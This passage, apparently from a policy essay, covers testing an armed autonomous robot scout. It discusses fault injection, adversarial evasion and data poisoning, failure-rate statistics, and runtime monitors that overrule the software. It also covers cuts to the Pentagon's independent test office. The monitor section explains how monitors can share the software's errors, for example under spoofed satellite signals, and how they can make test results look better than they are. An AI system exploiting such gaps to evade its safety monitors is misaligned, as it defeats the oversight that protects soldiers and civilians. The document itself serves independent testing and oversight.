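The guidebook suggests different tests for different human roles. When a person has to approve an action, testers should focus on whether the display supports an informed decision. When the person only supervises, testers should check whether the system detects problems and alerts the person, and whether that person responds well. When nobody can intervene, testers have to show that the machine acts reliably within the commander's intent. The scout needs all three kinds of test because its crew approves each target,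 supervises the driving, and can do neither after the link fails.

Testers also need a baseline for the results. The guidebook proposes the standards that human operators must already meet. For example, crewed scouts could search the same ground for the same hidden vehicles. If the robot finds seven of ten and the scouts find five, seven is a good score. The Army published no such comparison for the robots at Fort Carson.

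Soldiers should not know when a fault is coming. In one run, testers could cut the link to the scout as it drives downhill, 20 seconds after a soldier approved a target. They would record how long the scout took to detect the loss, how far it travelled before stopping and whether the gun locked. After restoring the link two minutes later, they would check that the earlier approval had not become active again. They would also measure how long the crew took to notice the break, and ask whether the soldiers believed the gun could still fire.

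Sensor faults can be less obvious than a lost link. If a camera fails completely, the crew sees a black screen, but a frozen video can keep showing an empty road after people have walked onto it. Testers could freeze the video without warning and record how long the soldiers keep relying on it. They should also combine faults, because mud on a lens and a weak radio link are likely to occur together in wet weather.

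Enemies will also try to cause faults, and the Department of Defense manual requires live-fire tests, which examine how weapons and vehicles withstand attack, to include attacks on the AI. These include evasion, in which an enemy changes something's appearance to fool the software, and data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data the software learns from. To test the scout against evasion, a separate team could disguise trucks however it liked and keep the disguises that worked best. The results would be much more informative than a score on vehicles the developers had positioned.

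### Monitoring in service

The manual requires testing to continue after soldiers receive a system. Each programme must prepare a monitoring plan and decide in advance what will trigger new tests. Testers are supposed to help detect "data drift", when the world gradually stops resembling the data the software learned from. They must also support ways to return to an earlier software version or a safer mode if something goes wrong.

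Soldiers may cause drift themselves by finding new uses for a machine. The guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. A unit might similarly use the scout to guard a gate. The speed, slope and weather would be within the envelope, but most of the people approaching would be civilians, so a much larger share of the software's alerts would be false.

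A robot that keeps learning in service is harder still to monitor. In another guidebook example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Its crew might hardly notice the change until they needed to cross a ploughed field. It would be safer to stop the scout from learning in service, collect its recordings and send out tested updates.

Directive 3000.09 also applies to those updates. The guidebook reproduces the rule, which requires testers to check that an update has not weakened critical safety features and to look for new operating states. An operating state for the scout might be "link lost, driving home, gun locked". As directed by DOT&E, each new state gets its own tests, and changes to the rules for moving between states may mean repeating the operational test of the whole system.

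### What a clean record can support

Even if the scout passes every test, its true failure rate may be above zero. If it fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate compatible with n clean runs is the one that makes this chance 5%, or about 3/n for large n.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
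|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

One scout making ten runs a day would need more than eight years to complete 30,000 runs. Twenty scouts could finish in 150 days, but only if none of them failed. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

Such low rates matter when a failure can kill someone. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during about 41,000 coalition sorties. If every sortie counted as one test run, testers would have needed about 60,000 runs without a shootdown to show that the rate was that low. No programme could have flown that many, and a peacetime test would probably have loaded the identification codes that were missing in 2003.

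The runs also have to be independent, and in practice they seldom are. Suppose the scout makes 300 clean runs, 30 at each of ten sites. If the site almost entirely determines whether the scout fails, the testers have learned little more than they would from ten runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26% instead of 1%. Driving the scout in 50 places would therefore be much better than driving it repeatedly around one range, even if it covered less distance in total.

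An enemy also weakens the calculation by choosing the conditions. A disguise that fools the software might turn up by chance in one test run in 1,000, but once the enemy discovers it, every enemy vehicle may carry it. The old failure rate is then a poor guide to how often the software will fail.

Software updates can reset the count of clean runs, because 300 clean runs are strictly evidence only for the version that made them. Testers can reuse some of that evidence if the changes were small and they can show that the rest of the software behaves as before. An army that updated the whole driving system every month and managed ten clean runs a day would never have direct evidence for a failure rate much below 1%. Frequent updates may still be worthwhile because the new version may be better, but testing will always lag behind the software.

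Giving the robot two separate protections can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the scout's main software requests an unapproved shot in no more than 1% of runs, and a separate lock fails to block such a request no more than 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, an unapproved shot should occur in at most 1 in 10,000 runs. Testers could have well over 95% confidence in that combined figure after 300 software runs with no unapproved requests and 300 lock trials with no failures. But a power fault that disables the lock and confuses the software would defeat both protections, so the engineers need to look hard for shared causes of failure.

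### Monitors that overrule the software

A runtime monitor is a separate protection that checks the robot while it operates and takes over if the main software approaches a limit. The guidebook describes it as a predictable "wrapper" around the autonomy, with the authority to put the robot into a safe condition. The monitor can follow a few simple rules even when the main software is far too complex to check fully.

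For a geographic limit, the monitor compares the scout's position and speed with the boundary its crew drew. At 40 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², the scout needs about 21 m to stop. If its measured position could be off by 10 m, the monitor has to trigger the brakes 31 m before the boundary. A simple controller then takes over braking and steering from the main software. This controller only has to stop the scout without tipping it over, so it doesn't need a map of the surroundings.

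Another monitor can block the gun from firing if the link is down, the approval has expired, or the barrel points outside a permitted arc. These conditions are easy to check, but they do not show whether the soldier approved the right target. If the software labels an ambulance as an enemy vehicle and a hurried soldier accepts the label, the monitor will detect a valid approval and let the gun fire.

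Monitors can also share the main software's errors. If an enemy sends false satellite signals that shift the scout's calculated position by 200 m, a monitor using the same signals will enforce the boundary in the wrong place. A second way of measuring position, such as counting wheel turns from a known starting point, could reveal the error. The safe condition may also be dangerous, since a scout that stops at its boundary could block the only road out. According to the guidebook, a boundary involving many conditions is hard to define, and the monitor needs its own tests.

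Monitors can also make test results look better than they are. Suppose the scout completes 300 runs without an accident, but the monitor had to intervene ten times. Those ten successful interventions are compatible with a monitor that fails up to 26% of the time. If the scout then moves to harder ground where it needs intervention in one run out of five, about 5% of runs could end in an accident. Testers should therefore count every intervention as a failure of the main software, and deliberately trigger the monitor hundreds of times to measure its reliability.

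### Cuts to the independent test office

Developers and the officials buying a robot have reasons to view these results favorably. Congress set up DOT&E more than 40 years ago amid concerns that the armed services were not testing weapons adequately, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025). In *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, the watchdog group POGO stresses that operational tests examine both whether a weapon meets its specifications and whether it is useful in combat.

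In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It previously had 126 authorised civilian positions. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that the cuts also halted work the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre, did for the office.

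GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know well. Stopping a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staff identified gaps in electronic-warfare expertise. An evaluator would need that expertise to judge whether the jamming in the scout's test was realistic. Staffing recovered slightly, to 45 positions by September 2025.

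The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts explain at most part of this drop, because some programmes had finished their tests and others had ended or merged. The office's coverage of fast-track programmes looks more worrying for robots. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes using the middle tier of acquisition, an accelerated route, and its staff feared that the services could use such routes to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not report a case of this happening.

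In November 2025, Hegseth said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Speed can protect soldiers, because if a robot scout arrives two years late, they have to check the road themselves in the meantime. His argument works well when the risk is that a robot will break down or cost too much, but badly when it might shoot the wrong person, because a fault missed before purchase becomes an operational risk once the robot goes to war.

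The public can see less of the office's work, too. Its annual reports used to be on its website, but readers now need a Pentagon access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), even though the law requires that the reports be published online. The public therefore can't check there what the latest report found about ground vehicles. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is plausible, because a table of the speeds and distances at which a robot fails to detect people would be useful to an enemy. The Pentagon could withhold such a table and still publish whether the robot had been independently tested and whether it passed.

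### Trials in ordinary units

A quicker alternative is to give robots to ordinary units and improve the robots in response to soldiers' complaints. The Army learned from trials with soldiers that Wingman's gun controls were confusing and that the 2024 platoon needed a third control vehicle. The XM30 trials at Fort Hood are also meant to let soldiers use prototypes before the Army chooses a winner.

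Robots are well suited to early trials because nobody is inside if one rolls over. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test-safety rules to the absence of a crew to make testing autonomous systems more efficient. The argument is much stronger for driving on an empty range than for live firing, because an uncrewed vehicle's machine gun can still endanger people outside it.

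Units could also supply the large number of runs that a small test team cannot. A battalion that used 20 robot scouts every day could reach 30,000 runs within months. Those runs would still be concentrated on the same training areas, and they would be of little use unless somebody recorded the failures. Ukraine's points system gives units no reason to do so.

Independent testers can take steps that a unit will rarely take itself, such as hiding the test data from the developers, jamming a link on a schedule the crew doesn't know, and giving another group the same task without the robot. They can also report a bad result without criticising their own commander's project. But a formal test may last only a few weeks, and it may come too late, after the developers have already replaced the software being tested.

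In December 2025, GAO recommended that Pentagon policy require testers to help shape acquisition plans, test in repeated rounds and get continuing feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the audit's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

It would probably be best to divide the scout's work by function. The guidebook describes certifying an autonomous system for one task at a time, much as soldiers qualify for one job before moving to the next. A unit could use the scout as an unarmed lookout almost immediately, and its recordings would go automatically to both the developer and the independent testers. Meanwhile, the testers could spend their limited time on the gun, the approval display and how the scout behaves when it loses its link. Any decision to arm the scout would wait for their results. If the gun failed those tests, the soldiers would still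 have an unarmed scout they knew how to use.
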